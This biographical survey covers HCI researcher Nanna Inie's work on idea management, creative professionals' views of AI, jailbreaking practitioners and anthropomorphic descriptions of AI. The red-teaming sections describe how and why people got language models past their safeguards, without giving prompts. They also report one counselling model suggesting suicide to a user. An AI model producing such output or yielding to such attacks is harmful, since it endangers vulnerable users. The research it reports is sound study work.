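# Nanna Inie: career and research on how people use and describe language models

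## Training and career, from Aarhus to Copenhagen

Nanna Inie is a Danish researcher in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computer systems and how to design them. She is an assistant professor at the IT University of Copenhagen (ITU). HCI draws on many other disciplines, including interaction design, user experience research and experimental psychology, according to *Human Computer Interaction and Design*, ITU's page about its research section. Inie entered the field through research on creativity. Her doctoral research was about designers and the notebooks, whiteboards and apps where they keep their ideas.

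Since late 2022, much of her work has been about generative AI, especially large language models (LLMs), systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Tech Policy Press, an outlet on technology and policy, introduces her through three papers: one on people who attack language models, one on whether human-like descriptions of AI affect trust, and one on the carbon emissions of AI use in HCI research. This work overlaps with her earlier research, since her surveys first covered generative AI as a creativity support tool. HCI researchers use that term for anything, from a notebook to software, that helps a person have, keep or develop ideas.

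Inie also kept using grounded theory, a method in which researchers build a theory from interviews or observations instead of testing one they already have. She used it to analyse her interviews with designers, and later her interviews with people who attack language models.

### The doctorate at Aarhus University

Inie did her doctorate in the School of Communication and Culture at Aarhus University, as a member of a research project called CIBIS (Creativity in Blended Interaction Spaces). She defended it on 9 April 2019. Aarhus lists four managers for CIBIS, including Peter Dalsgaard, a professor of digital design who wrote at least five papers with Inie between 2017 and 2020. The university did not name her supervisor in its leaflet for the defence, but Dalsgaard is the most likely candidate.

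Inie's dissertation, *How Interaction Designers Use Tools to Manage Ideas*, examined how professional interaction designers capture, organize, retrieve and share ideas during creative work. Interaction designers design apps, websites, services and other things that people operate. They manage ideas constantly, though hardly anyone teaches them how. Their ideas are hard to record, since a sketch does not easily show that a screen feels overwhelming. They also have to keep ideas for a long time, because an idea that does not suit this year's client may suit a later one.

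For this reason, Inie argued for studying designers in their workplaces. HCI researchers had mostly studied creativity in the laboratory, often with students, and had concentrated on methods for producing more or better ideas in a single session. Such a session ends before participants need to keep their ideas, and it misses the ideas designers have at lunch, in the car or at yoga class. Inie described the proposed change in biologists' terms, as a move from *in vitro* to *in vivo* studies.

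She began with a survey, *How Interaction Designers Use Tools to Capture, Manage, and Collaborate on Ideas* (Inie and Dalsgaard, 2017), which found no dominant tool and that each designer described their own process. For *Designing Idea Management Tools* (2018), Inie, Dow and Dalsgaard interviewed 16 designers, who found the tools rigid about the form in which an idea could be entered, inflexible in how they displayed it, and better at storing finished ideas than at helping anyone have new ones. *The Problem Solver and The Artisan Designer* (Inie, Endo and colleagues, 2018) dealt with old ideas. Some designers went back to finished projects to solve a similar problem, while others let ideas develop over long periods with no particular goal.

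The fullest account is Inie and Dalsgaard's (2020) interview study, *How Interaction Designers Use Tools to Manage Ideas*, which shares its main title with the dissertation. They interviewed 20 designers for about an hour each. Nine worked in Denmark, nine in California, one in New York and one in southern Germany, and they ranged from newcomers to people with more than 15 years of experience. The interviewers asked what each designer did, what they had done the last time they had an idea, and what an ideal tool would look like. They also asked for a tour of each designer's archive, which often brought up habits the designer had forgotten to mention.

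For the analysis, Inie and Dalsgaard divided the transcripts into small units of meaning and gave each a descriptive code. They then grouped the codes into a model of why designers manage ideas, what they do, what conditions affect their choices and what results. The model contains five activities. Designers can carry out each of them in a convergent way, working towards something specific, or in a divergent way, keeping the outcome open. That gives ten strategies:

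| Activity | Convergent strategy | Divergent strategy | What designers wanted from a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capturing | Saving | Externalizing | Speed and availability when saving; freedom of expression when externalizing |
| Developing | Advancing | Exploring | Efficiency when advancing; freedom and varied visualizations when exploring |
| Organizing | Archiving | Clustering | Reliable access when archiving; varied visualizations when clustering |
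| Retrieving | Extracting | Browsing | Quick access when extracting; inspiration when browsing |
| Sharing | Verifying | Collaborating | Accurate communication when verifying; freedom and overview when collaborating |

The first row matters most for her later work. A designer who photographs a whiteboard is saving an idea to find it again, while a designer who scribbles in a notebook may be externalizing, where the purpose is the writing itself. One participant had many notebooks and wrote in them to remember things, with little intention of looking anything up. A tool maker who treats note-taking only as storage will improve the search function, which wouldn't help that participant.

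Designers also used some tools for purposes their makers never planned. One participant kept a separate email account with one idea per thread, replying to a thread to contradict its idea and forwarding the thread to expand on the idea. Another kept her to-do list in a channel with only herself in it on Slack, a workplace messaging service, because she had Slack open all day. Inie and Dalsgaard therefore classified tools by what designers used them for, and paid less attention to their built-in functions.

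The researchers recruited only twenty people, through their own networks, mailing lists and Facebook groups, so the study cannot show how common any of these habits is. Interviews also cannot establish causes, and they record what people report doing, as Inie and Dalsgaard acknowledge. The archive tours only partly address this last problem. The ten strategies are best taken as a vocabulary for describing tools, which other researchers would have to test with other designers.

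In the dissertation Inie drew four design opportunities from all this:

- Tools could gather ideas from different sources into one archive automatically.
- They could bring old ideas back up when these become relevant.
- They could support the creative process as well as its product.
- They could translate between platforms, so that an idea does not get stuck in the app where it started.

She recommended that tool builders start from the designer and what the designer is trying to do, whereas existing software started from the object being designed.

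### Later studies of ideas, and the San Diego connection

Inie continued this line of research after she moved to Copenhagen. For *How Researchers Manage Ideas* (2022), she and her co-authors surveyed 51 academic researchers from a wide range of fields and interviewed 18. They described how researchers typically handle ideas and what makes a research idea good. They also sorted research ideas into four types: a question or problem, a method, a hypothesis or its antithesis, and a theory.

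The largest study in the series came out in August 2025, when Inie was already publishing on AI. In *How Creative Practitioners Use Tools to Capture Ideas*, Turco, Inie, Hollan and colleagues (2025), again including Dalsgaard, combined about 200 survey responses with 60 follow-up interviews. Participants worked in interaction design, research, music and graphics, so the researchers could ask whether the patterns belong to creative work in general or to one profession, which the study of designers could not show. They found that people's choice of tools reflected both the general needs of capturing ideas and the beliefs about the creative process in each field.

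Two of the collaborators in these studies, Steven Dow and James Hollan, are at the University of California, San Diego. Dow co-wrote both of the 2018 papers, and five of the 20 designers in the main interview study worked in San Diego. Inie may have had a research stay there, but that is a guess based on these facts. Neither Dow's page on their joint paper nor ITU's profile of Inie mentions one.

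### Projects at the IT University of Copenhagen

The earliest project on Inie's profile at the IT University of Copenhagen began on 13 June 2019, about two months after her defence. It concerned digital tools for academic reading and ran until March 2020. Louise Barkhuus led it, with Inie as co-investigator. From 2022 to 2023, Inie was a co-investigator on a project led by Claus Brabrand to improve the recruitment and retention of IT students. In a 2025 conference paper, she, Brabrand and others compared 30 years of data on women in computing degrees with the Human Development Index, a measure of countries' living standards.

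Between those two projects, Inie won her own grant. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, awarded her DKK 2,164,063 in 2020 for ATTiKA (Adaptive Tools for Technical Knowledge Acquisition). The project ran from 1 April 2021 to 16 October 2024, with Barkhuus and Brabrand as co-investigators and the University of Washington as partner. Inie set out to learn how to build digital tools that help people with different ways of learning acquire technical knowledge, which she defined as knowing how to complete a programming task and how to approach an open-ended programming problem. She planned to develop new methods for diagnosing learning styles, new measures of whether a tool helps, and prototypes.

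The project description also states the premise that "machines and tools should make humans smarter". A program that completed a student's exercise well would still fail this standard if the student learned nothing. Villum Fonden made the award two years before ChatGPT was released. By the time the grant ended, millions of students had a tool that could complete their exercises without teaching them anything.

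ATTiKA's visible results are quite different from its plan. The IT University of Copenhagen lists only one research output on the project page, the article on people who attack language models. Inie also credited the grant in a paper on generative AI and creative professionals. It is not clear from the project page whether the team built the adaptive programming tools.

### First work on generative AI

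That second paper marks the change of subject most clearly, although Inie had already done some work on AI. In 2022 she and Jeanette Falk, an interaction researcher, had published an article on learning about AI through game jams, events where people build a game in a short time. Late that year Inie, Falk and Steven Tanimoto, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, asked people who described themselves as creative professionals six open questions about AI. They received 23 responses over about two months, ten of them from Denmark, and reported the results in *Designing Participatory AI* (Inie, Falk and Tanimoto, 2023).

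The respondents were calmer than the public debate of the time. Three said outright that they worried about AI replacing their work, and three more worried to some degree. Nine did not worry at all, and six did not worry yet. Thirteen were more or less unreservedly excited. Some feared a flood of poor work, and one thought that image generators might weaken the "creative muscle" by skipping straight to a result. Inie and her co-authors took up that remark and asked whether people lose an ability when a computer takes over the thinking, or gain room for harder problems. Inie has since centred her research on what people may lose in skill, learning or judgment by handing mental work to generative AI.

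The authors also sorted the respondents' definitions of AI by technical depth and by how much agency, or capacity to act on its own, they gave the computer. Seven technically deep definitions and six superficial ones gave it none, while ten superficial ones gave it a lot. No definition combined deep understanding with high agency. With only seven people in the deep group, this is a hint at most, and the authors did not test whether understanding led people to attribute less agency. Most respondents came from software-related work, which the authors thought might have made them friendlier to AI than, say, painters. Inie later explored a related question in an experiment on what happens when descriptions present AI as human-like.

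### The link to the University of Washington

Inie's connection with the University of Washington in Seattle was through computer science. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), a paper about attacks on language models that she wrote with Jonathan Stray and Leon Derczynski, lists the Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science and Engineering as her first affiliation and ITU as her second. Emily Bender, the best-known of her Seattle co-authors, belongs to a different department, Linguistics, which is the affiliation Bender gives on their joint paper *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024).

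Tanimoto, who is at the Allen School, is a more likely host. In June 2023 he and Inie presented *The Creativity Game*, a simple online game that teaches basic concepts from creativity theory, such as novelty, value and constraints. It is on his publication list at the University of Washington. But their joint papers do not prove that he invited her, and neither the papers nor the two universities' pages on the collaboration name a host.

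The dates are uncertain too. Inie gave only her ITU address on the survey paper of April 2023, and the November 2023 paper lists the Allen School first. This suggests a stay in or around 2023, while ATTiKA was running with Washington as its partner. But affiliations are a rough guide to where authors were living, and these do not show when she arrived, when she left or what position she held.

### Present post

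Inie is now an assistant professor in software engineering at ITU, according to a speaker biography published by the Danish engineering newspaper Ingeniøren. In 2023 she listed her unit there as the Center for Computing Education Research. ITU lists her specialities as cognitive augmentation technologies (tools that extend what people can do with their minds), computing education, and AI security and safety. She is also affiliated with the Pioneer Centre for AI, a Danish research centre, which lists ITU as her employer.

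## Interviews with people who attack language models

The project on people who attack language models grew out of a collaboration between Inie and Leon Derczynski that began before ChatGPT was released. Derczynski works on natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language. In August 2021, he was an associate professor at the IT University of Copenhagen and Inie was a postdoctoral researcher there, according to *NLP Highlights* (2021), the university's notice about a podcast on which they discussed a joint paper. Derczynski later also worked at the chipmaker NVIDIA.

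That paper was Inie and Derczynski's *An IDR Framework of Opportunities and Barriers between HCI and NLP* (2021), where IDR stands for interdisciplinary research. They argued that the two fields could use each other's methods but rarely did. NLP researchers study the language people produce but seldom study the people themselves. Because these researchers are good at optimizing, it matters that they optimize for the right thing. For example, whether a machine translation is good depends on who needs it and for what, regardless of its score on an automatic metric. Similar problems come up when people annotate, or label, texts for a model to learn from. When annotators disagree about a label, one of them may know something the others don't, and HCI has methods for finding out whether that is the case.

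HCI researchers stood to gain automatic transcription of interviews and software that finds themes in large amounts of text. But few of them could program well enough to build such systems, and they might trust a number without knowing how an algorithm had produced it. NLP researchers and reviewers might look down on qualitative methods because they were unfamiliar with them. Vocabulary also caused trouble, since "coding" means writing software to a programmer and labelling interview transcripts to a qualitative researcher.

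The framework came out of a discussion between its two authors. They did not test whether such collaborations produce better research, but they tried one themselves for *Annotating Online Misogyny* (2021). With Philine Zeinert, they developed labels for misogynistic language through repeated rounds of annotation and used them to build a dataset of social media posts. In the framework, they had also recommended that NLP researchers use grounded theory to study phenomena that no theory yet covers, and in late 2022 they had such a phenomenon to study.

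### Twenty-eight interviews

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people began posting screenshots of jailbreaks, conversations in which they had got around the model's restrictions. Attacking a computer system had usually taken technical skill, but anyone who could write a sentence could try to jailbreak ChatGPT, and most readers could judge whether the attempt had worked.

Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people who attack language models in December 2022 and January 2023. They chose participants for their knowledge (purposive sampling), starting with those most active in online discussions of jailbreaks, and asked each interviewee to suggest others (snowball sampling). They stopped when new interviews no longer changed their categories. The participants included research scientists, a penetration tester, a game designer, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis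 farm.

The researchers held the interviews by video call and recorded 1,603 minutes in total, or just under an hour per interview. After the first interview, they began asking people to share their screens and attack a model while they talked, because concrete examples made the conversation more productive. Archive tours had served a similar purpose in Inie's interviews with designers.

The researchers transcribed the interviews with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system, a use that the 2021 framework had listed as a benefit for HCI. They analyzed the interviews by hand in four rounds. Two researchers annotated three interviews together. Three researchers then divided ten more between them and annotated another two together to make their tags consistent. Inie annotated the last 13 alone, so one person did the initial tagging for nearly half the interviews. The team attached 265 tags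 to more than 2,000 highlighted passages and grouped the tags into 16 categories and a remainder.

The third author, who had been one of the first three interviewees, joined after the first round. The other two invited him because they thought the analysis needed his knowledge of certain societal questions. They do not name him in the article, but he was almost certainly Jonathan Stray of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley, who is their only co-author and is thanked among the participants. The other two had annotated his interview before he joined, which reduces the conflict of interest, but a member of the community still helped decide how to describe it.

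Inie and colleagues posted a preprint in November 2023 and published the article in the journal PLOS ONE on 15 January 2025.

### What the participants did, and why

The interviewers asked participants what they called the activity. Six said prompt engineering, four said red teaming and four said prompt injection. Others suggested scrying, alchemy or spellcasting, and one answered with an artwork of their own. Red teaming is originally a military term, from war games in which a red team plays the enemy in order to expose weaknesses. Inie and colleagues settled on "LLM red teaming", although only four participants had used the term, because of five features they found in the interviews:

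- The activity is limit-seeking. Participants wanted to find out what they could make a model do against its creators' intentions.
- It is non-malicious. They told the interviewers that they had no interest in doing harm or breaking the law.
- It is manual, in that people write the prompts themselves.
- It is a team effort, even without a formal team. Participants borrowed and modified one another's prompts, and were careful to give credit.
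- It takes an "alchemist mindset", a willingness to mix things together without knowing why some of the mixtures work.

The authors also sorted the attacks into 12 strategies and 35 techniques.

Most participants attacked models in their own time, out of interest. One described a trance of trial and error that could last an hour or two. Another, asked about the purpose, replied, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Some had professional reasons, because they worked on a company's red team or hoped to be hired for one. Social media attention was another motive, and one participant's joke with ChatGPT had reached about 100,000 people.

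Many participants were also worried. One wanted the public to see that a clever opponent could break the models' safeguards immediately, so that nobody would believe the companies had the models under control. Several doubted that offensive language, which got most of the press coverage, was the most serious harm. Participants more often brought up misinformation, automated hacking and the ease of breaking into any system that takes instructions in ordinary language.

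The researchers drew two distinctions from these remarks that they had not found in earlier lists of harms: whether the person prompting the model is trying to get the harmful output, and whether that person or someone else is exposed to it. Someone who spends twenty turns coaxing a model into an insult is unlikely to be shocked by it. One participant, by contrast, typed some ordinary problems into a counselling model and got a reply suggesting suicide.

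Inie and her co-authors also collected metaphors, because a metaphor can help people think about an unfamiliar system and influence their reasoning without their noticing. Participants most often described the model as a fortress, with guards to bypass and walls to get around. The next most common metaphor was an object they could push into a corner. Others talked about steering the model like a vehicle, bending it like a material, or morality being "baked into" it. One participant spoke of subjugating the model, and later asked the researchers not to attach his name to that quotation.

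The title echoes a habit in Twitter group chats of calling prompts spells and models demons. One participant liked the habit and thought it kept him honest by reminding him that he was playing with something he did not understand. Another liked the phrase "trying to provoke language models" but noticed that it made the models sound human. Inie took up this problem in later work.

Most participants had no system for keeping their prompts and results, only scattered notes and documents, and many thought they ought to be more organized. This finding would have been familiar to Inie from the study of designers.

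### How far the findings hold

The absence of malice is the hardest of the five features to accept as a finding. It rests on participants' own accounts, and Inie and colleagues concede that people were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. They also recruited people who posted their attacks in public, which someone planning a fraud has little reason to do. And they made good intentions part of the definition of red teaming, which excludes anyone who attacks a model to steal data. The interviews are evidence that a community of well-meaning attackers existed, but not of what share of all attackers belonged to it. Inie has since co-edited the proceedings of a 2025 workshop on misunderstood, misguided and malicious use of language models.

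The study's design also made it more likely that the findings would describe manual work and a team effort. The researchers excluded automated attacks because they were interested in people who write prompts. They also used snowball sampling, which finds people who know each other, so the researchers were likely to hear about a community.

The sample was overwhelmingly male. The researchers approached twelve practitioners who were not men, and four agreed to an interview. They suggest they found few women because women report less interest in tinkering with technology, and leave the idea for others to test. A lack of interest in tinkering would not explain why eight of the twelve practitioners did not take part.

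A later survey, conducted in summer 2024, covered 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least once a week. Grosse and Ebert (2025) report in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* that about a quarter had tried jailbreaking, meaning they had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused to produce. Entertainment, testing boundaries and looking for specific information were about equally common motives. Women made up 42% of the sample but only 26% of the jailbreakers, so the gender imbalance in the interviews is probably not just due to chance in recruitment. However, gender did not predict who jailbreaks when Grosse and Ebert considered several characteristics together.

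Grosse and Ebert take their results as confirmation of the interview study. This is fair for fun and curiosity, although they counted anyone who had tried to attack a model even once, a much wider group than the enthusiasts of 2022. Their results add little about malice, because none of the three motives they asked about was openly malicious.

Inie and colleagues anticipated the complaint that 28 people are too few, and headed their reply "How Many Bloody Examples Do You Want?", the title of an article on qualitative research. They wanted to discover what people do, which they say generally comes before anyone has a hypothesis to test. They argue that a way of attacking models counts even if only one person uses it, and that outliers are as interesting as the average. They therefore mostly avoided numbers. In the article, "most" means more than 14 participants, "many" or "several" means seven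 to 13, "some" means four to six, and "few" means two or three.

This is a good defence of a catalogue of motives, metaphors and techniques, but a weaker one of general claims about the activity, such as that it is driven mainly by curiosity and fun. Those claims depend on how many attackers feel that way, and the interviewees were not a representative sample of attackers.

They also call their findings a snapshot of late 2022 and early 2023. Many of the techniques no longer worked on the most popular models by publication, partly because participants had shared them so openly that developers could respond. The researchers expected the thinking behind the attacks to last longer, and they note that later classifications of jailbreaks largely overlap with theirs. This overlap supports their account of the techniques, but it isn't evidence about who attacks models or why.

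### Red teaming as a job

Formal red teams for language models barely existed when the interviews took place. They have since become a normal part of AI development, and two newer interview studies describe people who are assigned to do red teaming or who research it.

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did or managed red teaming in companies, universities and government projects. Red teams often could test a system only after developers had built it, and occasionally only just before its release, when a serious flaw would be expensive to fix. One participant recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that his team should let the blue team, the defenders, win. Another team got into the back end of a weather-prediction system, and its managers angrily ordered the team to stop. An outside expert on a government project used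 a list of four to five thousand sensitive keywords and wrote prompts to test whether the model would reproduce them.

Participants described labelling violent or pornographic output as exhausting, and most of their companies offered no psychological support. One woman reported that her managers had gradually moved the pornographic material from male to female red teamers. A study of volunteers would have been unlikely to uncover this, because volunteers choose what they look at. Most of the red teamers distrusted the automated tools available to them, so they still did the work largely by hand.

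*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people about creating and reusing datasets of adversarial prompts. Automation had gone further in this group. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the interviews are better evidence about research groups than about companies. Twenty thought of red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. They cared about how often attacks succeeded and how much of the space the attacks covered. Many relied on language models or other software to judge the results, because there were too many for people to read. One interviewee had helped run a competition that produced more than two million chats.

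Some of these researchers had become interested after seeing the jailbreaks that users posted online, the activity Inie and her co-authors had studied. But one of them thought that rewriting prompts contributed little to the technology. Inie and her colleagues compare prompting to a craft and believe that something is lost when researchers reduce it to an automated process.

The three studies differ in country, date and type of participant, so the workplace cannot explain all the contrasts between them. They do suggest which of the five features are more general. All three groups looked for a model's limits, although managers sometimes restricted the search. Open sharing and the pleasure of tinkering seem specific to the volunteers of 2022. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also found that none of their participants had worked on red teaming with anyone outside computer science, and that participants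 rarely considered which users a harmful answer would affect. Inie and Derczynski had made much the same criticism of NLP five years earlier.

### Creative professionals in the same months

At about the same time, Inie also came to generative AI through the survey of creative professionals that she ran with Falk and Tanimoto. They circulated it through their own networks and on social media. The respondents included game designers, an illustrator, a software engineer, a librarian and a woman who taught programming to children. About half were asked about worry before excitement, and the rest were asked in the opposite order, so that the order would not influence everyone's answers in the same way. The researchers then labelled the answers and grouped the labels into themes.

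Inie and her co-authors asked respondents whether a computer could have creative ideas, and gave them a standard definition of a creative idea as original, useful and surprising. Some thought a computer could meet this definition, and pointed out that people also recombine what they have seen before. Others added conditions, such as intention, feelings and self-awareness. The researchers found it interesting that thinking about machines had led people to different ideas of what creativity involves.

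Respondents who did not fear for their jobs said that AI needed human input, that its output was unconvincing, or that their own work was too complex for it to imitate. They were judging the systems of late 2022, and the researchers expected both the technology and people's opinions to change quickly. Only one respondent raised copyright directly, although many established artists were already objecting to the use of their work as training data.

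The hopes were mostly practical. People expected to spend less time on repetitive tasks and to get inspiration from quickly generated examples, and some thought their work would improve. The authors classed this inspiration as help with the "divergent" part of the creative process, the word Inie had used to describe designers who keep an outcome open. Two respondents also imagined AI supporting convergent work, such as making decisions.

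Inie and colleagues used their survey to argue for participatory AI, in which the people a system will affect help to develop it. The idea grew out of participatory design, which emerged in the 1970s to give workers a say in their workplace computer systems. They proposed helping creative professionals understand, cope with, adapt to and exploit AI. They hypothesized that AI would reach its full potential only if creative professionals helped to develop it, but a survey of opinions cannot test this. They also did not examine whether respondents who understood AI better worried less about it, because they thought that would require a larger group.

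They put understanding first, and most wanted creative professionals to understand the tools' limitations, particularly how much agency a computer can have. They also argued that developers have an ethical responsibility to make their systems explainable to the public.

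## The trust experiment and the case against human-like descriptions of AI

By late 2023, Inie had twice studied people who described AI as if it were human. Some of the creative professionals credited computers with a lot of agency, and some of the red teamers called the models demons. Critics were warning that such language leads people to trust the technology too much. As far as Inie knew, nobody had tested that claim for descriptions of AI products.

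She worked on the study with Stefania Druga, a researcher in AI education, and two linguists at the University of Washington, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender. Bender had long argued in public for more accurate descriptions of language technology. The ATTiKA grant supported the study, which they presented in June 2024 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

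### How the experiment worked

Inie, Druga and colleagues use "anthropomorphization" for what a writer or designer does to make a system seem human, and "anthropomorphism" for the effect in the reader's or user's mind. They studied anthropomorphization by description, which covers the words that journalists, politicians and copy-editors use to describe a system. They left out anthropomorphization by design, such as a chatbot that calls itself "I".

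They also replaced "artificial intelligence" with "probabilistic automation". John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project. Bender (2026) says in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term does not refer to one coherent set of technologies, though people use it as if it did. The products in the experiment did different jobs, but all were supposed to be based on statistical analysis of large datasets.

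From earlier literature the authors took four categories of human-like wording. They spread these over eight types of product, and swapped them around for a second study so as not to read too much into one combination:

| Category | How the wording presents the system | Examples | Products in Study 1 | Products in Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognizer | As something that thinks | know, believe, decide | Recommender systems, personal assistants | Tutors, assisted shopping |
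| Agency | As acting with some intention or independence | collect, monitor, choose | Autonomous vehicles, drones | Recommender systems, personal assistants |
| Biological metaphor | As having a body or brain | neurons, synapses | Legal advice, health diagnosis | Autonomous vehicles, drones |
| Communicator | As taking part in a conversation | ask, tell | Tutors, assisted shopping | Legal advice, health diagnosis |

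The categories overlap, since a system that "decides" is described as both thinking and acting. The researchers found suitable words using FrameNet, a database of the roles that go with each word. "Imagine", for example, requires someone who imagines, so a sentence that puts a computer in that role anthropomorphizes it.

For each type, they invented two products and wrote a human-like pitch and a plain pitch for each product, all under 80 words. An email assistant called Cameron was "powered by artificial intelligence" in its human-like pitch and by "automatic pattern matching" in its plain one. Every participant saw all eight pairs of products and had to choose one product from each. In each pair, one product, picked at random, was shown with its human-like pitch and the other with its plain pitch.

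The experiment used two questions: which system would participants be more likely to trust for their own purposes (personal trust), and which would give better output for its users (general trust)? In Study 1, 333 people answered both. In Study 2, 307 people answered only the first and 314 only the second, in case answering one affected the other. The 954 participants were recruited through Prolific, mostly from South Africa and the UK.

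### The overall result

On personal trust, participants chose a human-like description 2,544 times (51.0%) and a plain one 2,441 times. The authors compared this with an even split using a chi-squared test (χ² = 2.13, p = .14). If wording made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 14% of the time, and researchers usually want less than 5%. On general trust, the totals were 2,529 and 2,439 (χ² = 1.63, p = .20).

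The preprint gives p = .09 for general trust and 14 degrees of freedom for both tests. A comparison of two totals has only one degree of freedom, so the p-values here are calculated with one. The overall result is not significant under either calculation.

The experiment was also large enough that finding no effect is informative. The true share for personal trust probably lies between about 49.6% and 52.4%, so human-like wording may have helped a little on average, but it can't have helped much.

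### Recommenders, assistants and age

There were exceptions, and the clearest are in the figures for personal trust:

| Choices, both studies | Human-like | Plain | Human-like share | Chi-squared | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All products | 2,544 | 2,441 | 51.0% | 2.13 | .14 |
| Cognizer wording | 667 | 585 | 53.3% | 5.37 | .02 |
| Recommender systems | 351 | 278 | 55.8% | 8.47 | .004 |
| Personal assistants | 348 | 276 | 55.8% | 8.31 | .004 |

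For recommender systems, people chose between re-Commender, which suggests restaurants, and IntelliTrade, which suggests investments. The human-like and plain pitches for each system differed by only a few words. People chose re-Commender 216 times out of 308 (70%) when its pitch was human-like, and 186 times out of 321 (58%) when its pitch was plain and IntelliTrade's was human-like.

The cognizer result in Study 1 seems to come from the products that had cognizer wording, which were recommender systems and assistants. People chose the human-like versions of these 56.5% of the time. In Study 2, Druga and colleagues used cognizer wording for tutors and shopping services instead, and people chose the human-like versions 49.8% of the time. Recommenders and assistants now had agency wording, and people still preferred their human-like versions, by 55% to 45%. The researchers therefore suggest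 that human-like language, whatever its kind, affects people's choices more for some products than for others. They don't establish why, and for general trust the preference was still significant only for recommender systems.

Other exceptions are weaker. In Study 1 people preferred the plain descriptions of the drones, by 179 choices to 135, but in Study 2 the split was 154 to 151. The paper also reports that people favored the plain version of Judy, a system for jurors, and the human-like version of its rival JurisDecide, a system for lawyers. But 346 participants happened to see that combination and only 274 saw the opposite one, so the counts would lean this way even if nobody cared about the wording.

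Age was the only personal characteristic with a significant association, and only for personal trust (p = .048). People aged 61 to 65 strongly preferred human-like descriptions, while those over 65 strongly preferred plain ones. There is no obvious reason for preferences to reverse at 66, and the two groups had only 26 and 37 members. The authors ran 30 such tests, covering five characteristics and two questions in each of the two studies and in both combined. Two tests were significant, and chance alone would probably have produced one or two. The authors decline to generalize from the age groups, which seems right.

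### What the participants were thinking

About 640 people made the 4,985 choices on personal trust, and the analysis treats each choice as independent. This matters little for the overall test, because the survey randomized the wording separately for each pair. If wording affected nobody, each choice would still have a 50% chance of favoring the human-like wording, whatever the person's other choices. But if some people consistently prefer human-like language and others consistently dislike it, the estimates are less precise than they look, and the two reactions could cancel out to an average near 50%.

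A more serious problem is that some participants did not realize the plain descriptions were about AI, as their optional written answers show. One preferred JurisDecide because "this one doesn't use neural networks", although its plain description had called them "weighted networks". Another trusted Cameron with personal data "more than any AI". People who dislike AI may have chosen plain descriptions for a reason unrelated to human-likeness, which could have cancelled out a preference for human-like wording among others. The authors see the misunderstanding as a risk of plain language in general.

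In a companion paper, *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, Inie (2024) analyzed 3,099 written answers from more than 450 people in over 30 countries. She labelled about 500 answers and grouped the labels into five lines of reasoning. She then tested and revised these against the remaining answers, ending with four: human favoritism, the black box, OPSEC (operations security), and "wicked world, tame computers".

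Human favoritism is the belief that a system can't perform as well as a person and therefore deserves more trust when a person is involved. Many respondents preferred a driverless bus to a driverless truck because they assumed the bus would have a driver, although the pitch mentioned none. A few applied the same reasoning to the software itself and trusted the language tutor Lingua more because it seemed "more human".

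People also chose whatever looked more useful to them or less dangerous if it failed. One participant would rather have AI transport goods than passengers. Some of the reasoning relied on guesses, such as that a drone must be more accurate over the sea because it is easier to build. Inie mostly avoids counting the answers, for the same reasons as in the red-teaming study, so it is unclear how much each consideration mattered. The answers do suggest why wording had so little effect overall, since participants had many other reasons for their choices.

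The experiment required participants to choose one product even if they distrusted both, and several said they had picked the lesser of two evils. It therefore measured which product people trusted more, and could not detect whether human-like language raised or lowered trust in both. It also tested a single brief exposure to pitches that the authors had deliberately filled with human-like words.

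Later evidence is broadly similar. In June 2026, another group of researchers compared human-like and plain descriptions and found no substantial effect on people's perceptions of AI, though they did not rule out an effect from long exposure. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied how 270 Reddit users in the United States perceived an AI assistant built into a platform. Participants who saw the assistant as more human-like also tended to think it meant well, but were not reliably more likely to think it competent. This is only a correlation, because the researchers varied how many functions the assistant displayed and whether it gave a reason, not how human-like it was. Still, it suggests that a question about "more correct or more helpful output" could miss some effects of human-like language.

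Ibrahim and Cheng's *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) cites the experiment for more than it found, listing it among works that associate human-like perceptions of AI with inappropriate trust. Inie and her co-authors discuss that risk in their literature review, but their results give it little support.

### Wishful mnemonics

Bender and Inie (2026) nevertheless went on to argue against human-like descriptions in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, a January essay for Tech Policy Press. The essay takes up a 1976 complaint by the computer scientist Drew McDermott that programmers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". He called these names wishful mnemonics. A programmer who uses such a name assumes what they still have to show, and may be the first person fooled by it. McDermott suggested calling that part of the program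 "G0034" instead and seeing whether anybody could still be convinced that it understood something.

The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, had already extended the complaint to the tests researchers use to measure progress. If they name a test after reading or question answering, a high score soon leads to headlines claiming that computers read better than people. Mitchell also suggests ways to avoid the problem. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), one could replace "the system knows the answer" with "the system's output contains that answer".

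Bender and Inie describe several kinds of misleading language. Words such as "reasoning" and "skills" imply a mind, and so does "ignore", since only something that can pay attention can ignore anything. "ChatGPT helps the students" makes the software the actor and leaves out the people who built it or chose to use it. "Asked", "told" and "lied" imply that the system understands communication and wants to take part in it. Calling a chatbot a friend treats a one-sided feeling as a relationship.

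Their main advice is to describe what people use a system to do, and often to specify its inputs and outputs. They would call a model "good for" something rather than "good at" it. With Zukerman, they develop this advice in a *First Monday* article, which Glessmer (2026) summarizes in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'"*. They now have eight categories, including emotions, human roles, and names and pronouns. They would rewrite "speech recognition" as "automatic transcription" and "the model shows bias" as "the model reflects bias".

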